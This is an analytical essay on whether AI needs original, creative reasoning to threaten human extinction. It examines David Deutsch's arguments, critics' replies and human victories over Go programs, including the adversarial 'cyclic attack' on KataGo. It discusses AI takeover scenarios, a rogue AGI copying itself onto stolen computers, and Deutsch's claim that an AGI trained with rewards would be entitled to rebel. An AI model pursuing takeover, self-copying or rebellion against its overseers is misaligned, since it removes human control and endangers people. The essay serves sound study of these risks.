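# Does an AI need original reasoning to threaten human survival?

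## The argument and its premises

Some researchers fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. One reply from critics, referred to here as the novelty argument, is that a machine could not wipe out humanity while people fight back unless it could solve problems nobody has met before. The critics hold that it could do this only if it could think up new solutions as people do. Much of the argument goes back to David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, whose theory links the ability to solve unfamiliar problems to the ability to create explanations.

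A hypothetical attack illustrates the dispute. A computer program has broken into the control system of a country's electricity grid and is switching off one substation after another. Its designers expected the engineers to change passwords and restore backups, and prepared it for both. Instead, the engineers cut the data lines, send crews to work the switches by hand and pass instructions over amateur radio. None of the program's existing commands can reach a switch any more. The program may keep sending them anyway, in which case people have won. It may try variations on its old methods until one happens to work. Or it may work out what the crews are doing and devise a response that nobody taught it. Critics who make the novelty argument expect every existing machine, and bigger versions of the same machines, to keep sending the useless commands. Their opponents think the outcome is much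 less certain, and some doubt that the attack would last long enough for anyone to reach the switches.

### The machines in question

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or finding tumours in scans, often better than any person. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, and people can use it to write, translate or produce computer code. An agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, taking actions such as running code or sending messages and adjusting to the results. Many recent agents are built on a language model.

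Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. *Are AI existential risks real*, a Brookings policy analysis, describes generally intelligent systems as those that match or surpass human intelligence, and argues that safety measures become necessary as developers approach them. For the critics, a true AGI can create new explanations in any field, as people can. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that a true AGI could learn to win at chess but could also decide not to, or invent another game, while a chess engine can only look for a win. A system might therefore match people on every laboratory test and still not count as true AGI for these critics.

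The blogger behind Deep Dish, who once feared human extinction from AI but no longer does, distinguishes three properties that people often confuse when they talk about "intelligence". Intelligence is the ability to solve a broad range of problems, agency is the pursuit of one's own goals, and creativity is the ability to produce new explanatory knowledge. A pocket calculator, for example, solves problems but has no agency, while an amoeba has agency but almost no intelligence. The blogger says current AI has neither agency nor creativity, but the novelty argument requires only that it lack creativity. A machine with no desires of its own could still carry out a harmful plan that somebody gave it.

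### The four premises

Critics usually make the following claims piecemeal, in interviews and essays. Put in order, they form an argument:

1. Causing human extinction against resistance is an open-ended task, and it throws up novel problems, meaning problems for which no known method, and no small variation on one, gives a solution.
2. A system that cannot originate solutions fails at novel problems.
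3. Only a true AGI can originate solutions.
4. Present systems and their scaled-up successors (the same designs with more data and computing power) are not true AGI.

Conclusion: present systems and their scaled-up successors pose no extinction-level risk by themselves.

The argument is valid. Write E for "the system could cause extinction by itself", N for "it can solve novel problems", O for "it can originate solutions" and G for "it is a true AGI". Premises 1 to 3 form a chain, E → N → O → G, in which each arrow means "only if". Anyone who accepts the chain and denies G must also deny E. However, each arrow has to hold without exception. If someone gives each of the four premises a 90 per cent chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If a premise failed, the conclusion could still be true, since an AI might be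 harmless for some other reason, but the argument would no longer establish it.

The best support for premises 1 and 2 is an example Deutsch gave in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker. Deutsch said that nobody in 1900 could have guessed that the properties of the uranium atom would matter to the electricity supply in 2000. A machine built in 1900 and unable to think of uranium would have searched the options its builders allowed and then got stuck, without ever inventing nuclear power. Since nobody can tell beforehand which knowledge a problem will require, any fixed list of permitted ideas eventually becomes inadequate. But Deutsch was talking about invention, and applying his point to conflict needs a separate argument. Human opponents create obstacles on purpose, which supports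 the critics. However, unlike an inventor who has to supply a country with electricity, an attacker can often choose which problem to work on.

In the interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel challenged Deutsch on premise 3. Patel asked whether a program that learns from financial history and is told to make a trillion dollars on the stock market would not be a very powerful AI without being an AGI. Deutsch answered that the value in such a case lies in the human idea of where to look for profitable trades. When Patel brought up AlphaZero, which learned board games almost from nothing, Deutsch granted that a machine might find its own approach in chess, but said it could not do so in the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge. He gave the example of the idea that people would want a smartphone, and said, "An AGI could have that idea, but no AI could."

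Of the four premises, only premise 4 concerns particular machines at a particular date. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a recorded talk, Deutsch held that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. The Deep Dish blogger wrote in 2025 that until true AGI arrives "there won't be any zero-to-one leaps without a human in the loop". New results can overturn a claim like that more easily than a claim about what problem-solving requires.

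The four premises don't imply that a true AGI would be safe. Deutsch thinks AGIs could be very dangerous, exactly as humans are. He told Walker that if an AI doom ever came, the most likely cause would be a revolt by AGIs whom people had enslaved.

### Grades of novelty

"Novel" can mean at least three things, and much of the quarrel depends on which one a speaker has in mind.

The mildest grade of novelty is a new instance of a known type. Deutsch gave Patel the example of a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest, steering through a pattern of trees that no wolf has ever seen. He attributes this to a very sophisticated inherited program, not creativity, because the same program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same place. In the grid contest, a substation with an unfamiliar layout would be a new instance, and many machines can handle those.

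Combining known methods in a new way requires more originality. Jon Udell, a software writer whom the programmer Simon Willison quoted in August 2025, thinks that genuinely new ideas are very rare and that most creative acts recombine old ones. He does not expect language models to produce genuinely new ideas, but he thinks they greatly boost people's ability to recombine old ones. The grid program would reach this grade if it combined a familiar telephone fraud with a familiar break-in and so got the repair crews sent home.

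A new explanation is an account of how something works that nobody had before and that no rearrangement of existing methods would give. The explanation of nuclear fission was one. In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, the Deep Dish blogger proposes a test for telling new explanations from rearrangements. He predicts that an AI trained on music only up to the sixteenth century would never arrive at major and minor keys or the complexity of the fugue, however well today's AI can imitate Bach. It is a good test, but he does not report that anyone has tried it.

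Premise 1's definition of a novel problem includes problems that demand a new explanation and excludes new instances. Combinations of existing techniques fall in between. If a clever combination counts as originating a solution, premise 3 becomes hard to believe, because systems well short of true AGI seem able to combine things. If only a new explanation counts, premise 3 is easier to defend, but premise 1 needs much more support, because critics must show that killing everyone would require discoveries and that an unexpected mixture of existing techniques would not be enough. The conclusion follows only if every premise uses the same standard of novelty, and a shift in that standard is easy to miss.

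### Three senses of "unforeseen strategy"

Both sides appeal to strategies that somebody failed to foresee, and they mean different things by it.

Critics mean a strategy the machine cannot handle, such as propping a lift open with a suitcase. The doors close, touch the suitcase, open, and repeat the cycle for as long as it is there. Deutsch's example, again to Patel, is a dog caught in a bush, which keeps shaking itself because it doesn't understand that it could get free by briefly making matters worse. He adds that a dog's inherited programming could easily include the trick if its ancestors had needed it often, so the failure shows a gap in one program, not a limit on programs in general. The engineers with their hand-worked switches are hoping the machine has a similar gap.

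Their opponents often use "original reasoning" to mean a strategy that people cannot foresee. For example, a weekend chess player may lose to a phone because of a quiet pawn move whose purpose becomes clear only ten moves later. Conitzer, writing about how hard it is to instruct a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people in every area), expects it to have options that humans "could not have dreamed of".

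A machine can also use a successful strategy without understanding it. For example, a marketing program sends out emails with thousands of different subject lines, keeps the ones people open, varies those and sends again. After a few weeks it has found wording that reliably gets people to click, though it contains no theory of curiosity or greed. The lack of understanding defines this kind of case, whether or not the result surprises people.

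One machine can supply examples of all three. A chess program may surprise grandmasters with its moves and still be unable to respond when its opponent unplugs it. An example of people baffling a machine therefore does not refute the claim that machines can baffle people. A surprising move by a machine is also not evidence that the machine can cope with surprises itself.

### What the conclusion covers

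The conclusion is about extinction, meaning the death of everyone, and not about catastrophes that leave survivors who can recover. An event that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive. In Scientific American, a scientist at the research organisation RAND describes how a three-person team there looked for ways AI could cause extinction and would not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. This stricter standard helps the novelty argument, because survivors scattered over islands, mines and submarines prolong the contest, and each group is another chance for people to do something the machine cannot handle. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still expect AI to play a part in terrible disasters.

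The words "by themselves" narrow the conclusion further by excluding cases where people use an AI as a weapon, because those people can supply whatever originality the machine lacks. Pinker made this distinction in the conversation with Walker. He called the AI that turns everyone into paperclips preposterous, but said we do not know whether defenders will outsmart a malevolent person who uses AI to engineer a virus. An essay in the magazine Noema makes a similar distinction. It describes mass death from the misuse of AI that is not superintelligent as a real possibility, and extinction by a rogue superintelligence as unlikely though not impossible.

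### Where the objections strike

Premise 1 draws the most varied objections. Some opponents think a takeover needs mostly ordinary skills. A commenter on *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay against AI doom on the Effective Altruism Forum, says developers will train an AGI anyway in skills such as strategic planning, cybersecurity, persuasion and running large organisations. Others describe routes to catastrophe that need no new ideas. Speed also matters, because novel problems arise only if people have time to pose them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the case for alarm before criticising it, includes the possibility that minds only slightly more capable than ours could come up with highly destructive ideas.

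Strategies that people cannot foresee also bear on premise 1, because it includes the phrase "against resistance". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if its opponents cannot list its options in advance, and people cannot prepare for a move they have not listed. The objection is strongest for superintelligent machines, however, and a critic may answer that those would be true AGI anyway.

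Blind search means trying variations and keeping the ones that succeed, without knowing why they do. It counts against premise 2, because a pathogen gets past an immune system this way without originating anything in the critics' sense. Some people consider variation and selection a form of origination, in which case the same facts count against premise 3 instead. A Deep Dish reader who signs as Disagreeable Me takes that view, and proposes that a language model could generate many wild ideas, review them critically and vary the best. The blogger replies that this works where a computer can easily check the results, but that elsewhere a person still has to choose among them.

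Evidence about what current systems have done and arguments about what more training would add both challenge premise 4. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also suspect that people believe it out of wishful thinking. In *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?* they imagine dodos making films about the human invasion of Mauritius, in which the invaders have guns but freeze in existential despair just long enough for the birds to peck them to death. The real invaders had no such flaw to offset their guns, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why advanced machines should have one. The story is a fair warning against wishful thinking, but it gives no evidence on whether any existing machine can originate a solution.

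The danger from human misuse is consistent with all four premises. People who raise it can accept the critics' whole argument and still reply that its conclusion leaves out misuse, the case that worries them most.

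## Why critics tie danger to creativity

The novelty argument has two premises that depend on a theory of thinking. The first is that a system unable to originate solutions fails at novel problems, and the second is that only a true AGI can originate solutions. Deutsch's theory starts with a fact about computers, moves to a claim about explanations, and ends with a conclusion about danger. A reader can accept the early steps without accepting the later ones.

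### Universal computers

A universal computer, which Alan Turing described in 1936, can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time. Deutsch proved a related result about quantum computers, and he told Walker he thinks it implies that a universal machine can perform any computation that any physical object can perform. A brain is a physical object, so some program could make a computer do whatever a brain does, including think, and AGI must therefore be possible.

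Deutsch also argues, reassuringly, that an AGI is the most that any program could be, because no program can exceed the powers of a universal machine. People who fear superintelligence often say that it would be to us as we are to ants. Talking to Patel, Deutsch responded to a similar idea from the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks extraterrestrials might understand something beyond quantum mechanics that we cannot, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch said that our brains are already universal hardware, so they differ from any other thinking machine only in speed and memory, and technology can add both.

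He admits that speed and memory matter in practice. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, and for some lists a person could not finish the calculation within the age of the universe. The reassurance therefore counts only against the possibility of an AGI with thoughts we could never follow. We could still lose to an AGI whose reasoning we can understand, just as a chess beginner can follow every move of a lost game when the winner explains it afterwards.

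Universality also doesn't show how to write the program. Deutsch told Walker that a universal machine mainly lacks knowledge and comes with almost none built in. A similar gap exists for neural networks, the learning systems behind modern AI. Enthusiasts point out that for any function, some neural network approximates it as closely as anyone likes, and that a brain must be computing some function. Ben Chugg, a host of the Increments podcast whom Deep Dish quotes, answers that the approximation theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists. That network might have to be exponentially large, and the theorem gives no information about the networks companies are building.

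### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch thinks the missing program is one that creates explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks people do this by making a guess, looking for faults in it, and keeping what survives. His 2019 essay describes someone in prehistory watching another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To copy the procedure, the watcher must know what each action is for. He can't see an action's purpose, so he has to guess it, and he needs a way to correct his guesses because most first guesses are wrong.

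In Deutsch's view, Bayesian updating can only choose among existing guesses, not supply new ones. It raises or lowers the probability of a hypothesis as evidence arrives, by the rule P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence. The rule requires a starting value, P(H), for every hypothesis, and no one can assign a value to an idea that hasn't been thought of yet. A Bayesian can reply that an ideal reasoner would start with every possible hypothesis, though no real computer could work through them all.

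Deutsch sees the same process in every field. He told the interviewer Naval, in *Deutsch Files III*, that mathematicians also proceed by conjecture, and that their subject is special only because it deals with necessary truths. He believes there is just one way to create explanatory knowledge, so he calls anything that creates it a "person", whether biological or artificial. The talk that Deutsch and Siskin recorded includes the claims that "AGIs are people" and that shackling an AGI's thinking is slavery.

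Deutsch's next claim, which divides him from many of his opponents, is that any being that can create explanations is a universal explainer, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He thinks this ability does not come in degrees. According to Deep Dish's *Book Review* of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch's main book on the subject, he concludes from this that nothing in principle stops people from colonising the stars, ending death or solving any other problem that comes up. Deep Dish illustrates the leap from lacking this ability to having it with an example from the writer Sarah Constantin. Someone tries all the usual tricks on a broken gadget without success, then stops, looks at it differently and sees which part has to come off first.

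Deutsch's proof about computers does not establish that creativity is all or nothing. On *Strange Loop*, a podcast by the company Sana, he said that a person, a chess engine and a language model are all the same in terms of hardware. They differ in their programs, and he said we don't understand the program for an AGI even in principle. But if nobody understands that program, nobody can show that no other program comes close to it. The all-or-nothing claim is a conjecture based on an analogy with computers, which are either universal or not, and on the observation that people have explained things far removed from anything their ancestors needed.

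### Machines that improve by considering less

Deutsch's favourite example of uncreative software is the chess engine. Every chess position leads to a finite tree of possible continuations, and the engine searches for a branch that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too big to search in full. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking ten moves ahead (five by each side) gives 35¹⁰, or nearly three million billion, lines of play. Deutsch says every improvement since Turing designed a chess program in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to branches likely to lead to the goal. Faster chips helped too, so he exaggerates a little, but his general point is fair.

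An AGI would have to work without a fixed objective. Deutsch describes the search for understanding as a search through an endless space of ideas, in which objectives are themselves ideas that people create and revise along the way. On *Strange Loop* he gave the example of a gardener, who has no finished garden in mind and keeps conjecturing what it should be while working on it. A chess engine improves as its designers rule out more thoughts, whereas an AGI must be free to have any thought. Deutsch concludes that AI research is heading in almost the opposite direction from AGI, though he finds it useful and reckons that language models let him write about twice as fast as before.

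Deutsch extends this idea from chess to the world with his example of a machine in 1900 that could not think of uranium. When Pinker pressed him on the example, Deutsch told Walker's audience that the knowledge needed to win the Second World War had included pure mathematics and crossword solving. This example is closer to the novelty argument than the electricity example is, because code-breakers face problems set by an enemy. Deutsch also considered the objection that only great advances need unforeseeable knowledge. He answered that small advances always reach a dead end eventually, and the next step then lies outside the range of ideas set at the start.

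"Sooner or later" matters here because tasks differ in length. A power company that wants cheap electricity for a century will probably reach such a dead end, but an attack that lasts a week may be over before it reaches one.

### From creativity to danger

The theory so far implies nothing about whether people could defeat a machine, so the critics also need the claim that people could readily stop any AI that is not creative. Deutsch does not spell out an argument for this in the 2019 essay or in his conversation with Patel, but one can be reconstructed from his theory. People under attack would keep inventing new obstacles. A machine confined to the ideas that its makers or its training gave it would eventually meet an obstacle those ideas don't cover. People would then win because they could keep inventing, while the machine could not invent a way round.

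The passage in Deutsch's essay closest to the critics' argument is about minds whose creativity somebody has impaired. He writes that a person, human or AGI, whose creativity is "forced into a monomaniacal channel" becomes worse at "overcoming unforeseen difficulties". He has in mind fanatics and enslaved AGIs whom enemies of civilisation use as weapons. The critics extend this to machines that never had any creativity. The extension is reasonable, since a mind with no creativity should cope even worse than one with impaired creativity, but it goes beyond what he wrote.

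Deutsch draws his evidence from prehistory. He believes that our ancestors were capable of creative thought for hundreds of thousands of years but invented almost nothing, because their cultures crushed every attempt to deviate from tradition. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher known for his thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that turns the planet into paperclips, expects a single-minded AI to be terribly effective. Deutsch replies that single-mindedness has already been tried and that it produced stasis. However, he notes in the same essay that these stifled people outclassed all other large animals and rapidly became the top predator, so an impaired mind can still be far better than its opponents. The example is compatible with the critics' case only because an uncreative AI would face modern people, whose creativity nobody has crushed.

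Critics argue that anyone who fears extinction by AI faces a dilemma. People will outwit a machine that can't create explanations, and they can reason with one that can, because it is able to question its own goal. The paperclip machine would be impossible on this view, because the brilliance it needs to defeat us would also let it question why it should make paperclips.

Every machine either can reason originally or can't, so an opponent of the dilemma has to dispute the inference drawn from one of these two answers. There are good objections to both inferences.

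### Whether creativity comes in degrees

If machines can be partly creative, one might be inventive enough to get past human defences without questioning its goal. Patel argued for partial creativity using the example of a cat that wants to get through a closed door. It climbs onto a worktop and jumps at the handle, though it has never seen another cat do this or a person open a door that way. Patel thought the cat seemed to have made a conjecture and tested it, which would be at least a bounded form of creativity. Deutsch attributed the jump to an inherited program for dealing with branches that also works on door handles.

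That reply saves the theory but makes it less comforting. If a program without creativity can open a kind of door that its ancestors never encountered, then uncreative systems can cope with some obstacles that nobody prepared them for. How many depends on the program and the obstacle, and can't be determined just from knowing that a system is uncreative.

Patel also questioned whether all people are universal explainers. He cited a survey in which between 21 and 24 per cent of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these adults could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except for those with damaged brains. He argued that the rest lack software, meaning knowledge, habits of thought and reasons to learn. Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's ideas, says he would like to speak Mandarin but will never want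 it enough to do the work of learning it. Deutsch's relatives had never wanted to speak other languages but learned them quickly once they had to emigrate.

Patel objected, pointing out that the IQ scores of identical twins brought up in different families correlate at about 0.8, which is easy to explain if intelligence depends on the brain's hardware but hard to explain if it depends on choices. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere, and that this one might be due to some feature of how adults treat children that researchers have never thought to measure. That is possible, but until someone identifies the feature, Patel has the simpler explanation.

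The disagreement about the twins may not matter to the question of danger. Even if everybody could in principle invent quantum computing, given the right upbringing and unlimited time, hardly anybody would invent it during an emergency. The outcome of a conflict depends on what each side can work out before it loses, and that ability comes in degrees even if universality does not. Deutsch's own account of evolution implies this. He told Patel that there was probably a period when our ancestors had genuine creativity but ran out of mental resources so quickly that they could use it only to absorb their culture. Conversely, an uncreative program with vast resources might achieve a great deal.

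The word "readily" in the critics' claim also needs support. Patel raised with Deutsch the economist Tyler Cowen's worry that destruction is far cheaper than construction, and Cowen's question of what happens when a bomb costs 60,000 dollars. Deutsch replied that civilisation has become much safer over its history. He said that an asteroid ten kilometres wide would have wiped us out at almost any time in the past two million years, whereas today it would just mean higher taxes. He also doubted that people could end civilisation even if they tried, because there would be survivors. The asteroid example suits his theory well because an asteroid doesn't react to what people do, and astronomers can calculate its path long in advance, which gives people time to think. Defenders who first learn of an attack from its effects don't have that time, however creative they are.

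### Whether a creative machine would listen

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is true, a machine could understand every objection people raise to its goal and still pursue it.

Pinker put a version of the thesis to Deutsch, which he traced to the philosopher David Hume. He asked why a powerful computer should care whether it was a slave if nobody had given it a desire for freedom. Deutsch replied that such a machine wouldn't be general. If we want a system to be creative, he told Walker and Pinker, "then it can't be obedient." Pinker accepted that a creative machine would need freedom to explore any kind of knowledge, but could not see why it would also need freedom to choose its goals. A thermostat, he argued, has a goal and never reconsiders it. Deutsch answered that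 a thermostat is not creative.

He then argued that a creative machine in 1900, looking for ways to generate electricity, would need values to decide whether to pursue steam engines, electrochemistry or solar energy. It would also have to be capable of changing those values, or it would stop making progress once it had explored everything the original ones allowed.

Deutsch is too quick to conclude that a machine able to rethink its means would also rethink its ends. A machine whose goal is to produce electricity could choose between steam and sunlight by estimating how much each would yield, and it could revise those estimates repeatedly without ever asking whether electricity was worth having. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that some problems can't be solved by anyone who keeps the final goal fixed. The uranium example doesn't support that claim, because the engineers who built nuclear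 power stations were still trying to produce more electricity.

Pinker is no more worried about extinction than Deutsch is. He thinks that because goals are independent of intelligence, engineers can build very capable tools that never develop goals of their own. Yudkowsky and others who fear extinction conclude from the same independence that a capable machine may have terrible goals. Independence alone doesn't determine which outcome occurs, so the danger depends on which goals the machine acquires.

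Richard Meadows, who writes the blog Deep Dish, defended Deutsch's position in 2025. He argued that AGI was not close, that superintelligence was an incoherent idea and that the orthogonality thesis was probably wrong. He rejected the thesis on the grounds that people create moral knowledge as they create any other knowledge, by conjecture and criticism, so a mind able to do science can also do ethics. He noted that science and technology sped up in the same period as the abolition of slavery and the spread of the vote. He had gone further in his earlier book review, concluding that a mind more advanced than ours would also be morally superior.

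By 2025 Meadows no longer went that far. Readers had pointed out that humans have worked on morality for thousands of years and still do great evil. Meadows agreed and gave the example of factory farming, in which he estimated that people have bred and killed around two trillion animals. He wondered what a young AI's equivalent of pulling the wings off flies would be. He still claimed with confidence that an AGI would be able to explain its goals to us.

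Ali Afroz, a commenter, pointed out that even a paperclip maximiser can explain its goals, since it makes paperclips because somebody programmed it to. In his reply to critics on Deep Dish, Meadows admitted that the thesis is trivially true if it means only that people cannot force an AGI to do exactly what they want, since we can't force one another to do so either. He argued that this is the ordinary problem of living with other minds. But he acknowledged that those minds include serial killers and dictators, so the comparison hardly makes AGI sound safe.

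The psychologist Lance Bush raised a more basic objection to Meadows's claim that people criticise moral explanations and keep the best ones. People disagree about what "best" means, and Bush saw no reason why more thinking should make their values converge any more than their favourite colours. Meadows declined to argue with a specialist in the subject, but he passed on an example from Deutsch. A bestselling book by a slave would not have logically refuted the claim that providence intended black people to be slaves, but it would have ruined many of the explanations people used to defend slavery. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks facts are irrelevant to morals. However, it works on people who want their moral beliefs to make sense, and the two sides dispute whether every creative machine would want this.

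The dilemma is reassuring only if a machine that can reconsider its goal does so, and reaches a conclusion that suits us, before it does irreparable harm. Meadows counts serial killers and ruthless dictators as universal explainers who are open to good arguments, but people have had little success in persuading them.

Deutsch grants that AGIs could be as dangerous as humans. He said on *Strange Loop* that because humans are general-purpose explanation machines, there is no limit to how large our errors can be, including the destruction of our entire culture. An AGI would be such a machine too. He told Walker that nobody has a foolproof way to stop a person from becoming immoral, though he thinks open societies do very well, with at most one child in 100 million or so growing up to be a serious danger to society. At that rate, a world of eight billion people would have about 80 such people.

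Deutsch's remedy is to bring AGIs into society as full members, with rights and an education. In *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* (2026), a podcast interview, he holds that they would pose no greater risk than humans. But that depends on how their makers treat them. In his essay, he describes a stream of rewards and punishments imposed from outside as poison to an AGI, and argues that an AGI raised in mental slavery would be entitled to rebel. AI companies routinely train their systems with rewards. Deutsch doesn't expect this method ever to produce an AGI, but if he is wrong, his own theory implies that the AGI would be resentful.

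### Speed and copies

Society can tolerate 80 dangerous people partly because each has one body and thinks no faster than the police. A digital mind might run much faster, and its owner or the mind itself might copy it. Deutsch considers neither speed nor copying a special danger.

He told the hosts of *Strange Loop* that an AGI that thinks fast is simply an AGI with a fast computer, and that a human can have a fast computer too. He added that faster hardware can't hurry some work, such as an astronomer's collection of three years of data from a satellite. He and Pinker regard a runaway, in which an AI improves itself faster and faster, as one of the least plausible parts of the case for doom, because better hardware requires scientific experiments, which also take time.

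A standard formula from computer engineering gives the effect of faster thinking on a whole project. If f is the share of the project's time spent thinking, and the rest is spent waiting for the physical world, then making thinking s times faster makes the whole project 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person gets through a year's thought in under nine hours. If thinking made up half of a project, such a mind would finish it only about twice as fast. If thinking made up 99 per cent, it would finish about 91 times as fast. The disagreement therefore depends on f, which differs from task to task. It is low for astronomy and, as Deutsch says, very high for pure mathematics. Nobody in this debate has estimated it for an attack on humanity.

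Meadows changed his mind over this question. He reproduced a discussion between Chugg and his co-host, Vaden, who argued that a person with a supercomputer is already nearly equal to an AGI. Vaden gave the example of the unsolved question of why we sleep. He said a computer could go through hypotheses very quickly, but somebody would still have to recruit volunteers and build the apparatus. Chugg replied that people have handed over only a little of their thinking to machines, and that those who do creative work still think at "the speed of meat".

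Meadows sided with Chugg. He reasoned that if Popper is right that new knowledge begins with conjecture, a mind with access to every book ever written could do a great deal of useful thinking before it had to test anything. He still believed that no knowledge would be forever beyond human understanding, but he conceded that speed might make an AGI "a categorically different kind of being" and a far greater threat than any human child. He admitted he had no proof that an AGI would be no more dangerous than a human psychopath.

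The concession weakens Deutsch's claim that technology will equalise the two sides. Patel had already questioned whether people could easily expand their brains' speed and memory. Deutsch's argument shows that nothing in physics forbids it, but an AGI would run on fast hardware from its first day, while people would have to invent a way to attach such hardware to a living brain and then persuade one another to use it. Until then, people would be at a disadvantage.

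Copying raises a separate issue. Joel Hellermark, Sana's founder, asked Deutsch whether a billion minds at his level would be a massive advantage for humanity, and Deutsch replied that two such minds might be. He said people are valuable because they differ, whereas a billion copies would all compete for the same perfect job. Nor would an AGI usually want to clone itself, because the clone would need its own computer and a permanent right to it, like the recipient of a donated kidney. Deutsch's essay makes a similar reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that robots would be invulnerable to punishment because their software can be copied. It argues that copies are costly, that courts could fine a criminal AGI, and that the law already has ways to deal with a gangster boss who sends out minions to take the blame.

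All these replies assume an AGI that respects property, wants a job and is subject to the courts. That may well be true of most AGIs in a society that treated them decently. But the extinction argument is about an AGI that has turned against people, and such an AGI could run copies of itself on stolen computers.

The claim that copies would be redundant is also hard to reconcile with what Deutsch says about twins. He told Walker that the best explanation for why identical twins turn out differently may be that one of them decided autonomy mattered more to him than praise. Copies of an AGI would presumably diverge in the same way. If so, they could soon do different work, and a thousand of them would be worth much more than one. They might also quarrel or change sides, so a creative AGI could not count on its copies to obey it.

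Meadows thinks he is probably slightly closer to the people who fear AI doom than he was before he wrote his reply to critics. He still thinks that an AGI would be the same kind of being as us and could teach us whatever it knew, but he now disagrees with Deutsch's followers about precaution. He calls it totally reasonable to be cautious "this one time". He hopes for very capable AI tools but, at least for now, no AGI, and he treats the prospect of a creative machine as a reason not to build one.

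### Doubts that rest on other grounds

Some well-known critics who doubt that machines will take over do not rely on Deutsch's theory, and some of their views contradict it. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible because the brain is a complex system, and no mathematical model can capture its behaviour well enough to run on a computer. If they are right, Deutsch's argument fails at its first step, because he infers that AGI is possible from the claim that a universal computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain. Their position is more reassuring about AGI than his, since it rules out a creative machine permanently, but it does not show that people would defeat a machine that falls short of AGI.

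Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text and lack a working model of the physical world to plan with. He expects other designs to succeed, and he wants their builders to give them fixed objectives and built-in guardrails so that they stay under human control. Such a machine would be as capable as a person and still do as it was told, a combination Deutsch considers contradictory.

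## When people beat machines with moves the machines cannot handle

Deutsch's theory predicts that a system unable to originate solutions will fail at novel problems. This is the second premise of the novelty argument, and games come close to testing it. Programs have become far stronger than any human at several games, but people have kept looking for ways to beat them and have occasionally found a strategy the program could not handle, including one that a human beginner can learn to counter. The best-documented cases date from 2016 to 2024, so the programs are old, but each case has a clear record of who won and how often.

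### Lee Sedol's move 78

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), described Lee as the best player of the last decade.

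Lee played difficult moves to unsettle the program in the first game, played safe in the second and started an all-or-nothing fight in the third, but lost all three. AlphaGo was ahead in the fourth game too, until Lee's move 78, which commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Its value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position, still gave around 70 per cent at move 79 and dropped sharply only at move 87, according to a message from Hassabis quoted in WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016). Lee won that game but lost the fifth.

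Google put the chance of a human playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000, the same figure it gave for AlphaGo's own move 37 in the second game. Lee had found an idea that the program could not handle, during a game that counted and without extensive rehearsal. But he managed this only once in five games, and Aja Huang of DeepMind said that June that the team had fixed the weakness. The Go software site AI Sensei reviewed the game in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) and found that a newer program, KataGo, would keep a comfortable lead after move 78. KataGo, however, had a much worse weakness.

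### The cyclic attack on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an attempt to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores what might follow each move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

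Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a way of playing designed to exploit one opponent's weaknesses, rather than trying to build a better Go player. Their attacking program started with a random network and repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could not read the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could query the network for KataGo's likely next moves and plan around them. A random player would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, so the researchers began with an early, weak version of KataGo. As the attacker's results improved, they moved on to stronger versions, and then to versions with more search.

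The first attacker exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It lured KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead on points, and won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of the rematch, so they repeated the training against the patched program.

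The second attacker discovered a strategy called the cyclic attack. The attacker places a group of stones where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from the outside and slowly fills the empty points next to it. KataGo has many chances to rescue the ring, for example by capturing some of the stones around it, but it plays elsewhere until the ring can't be saved. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

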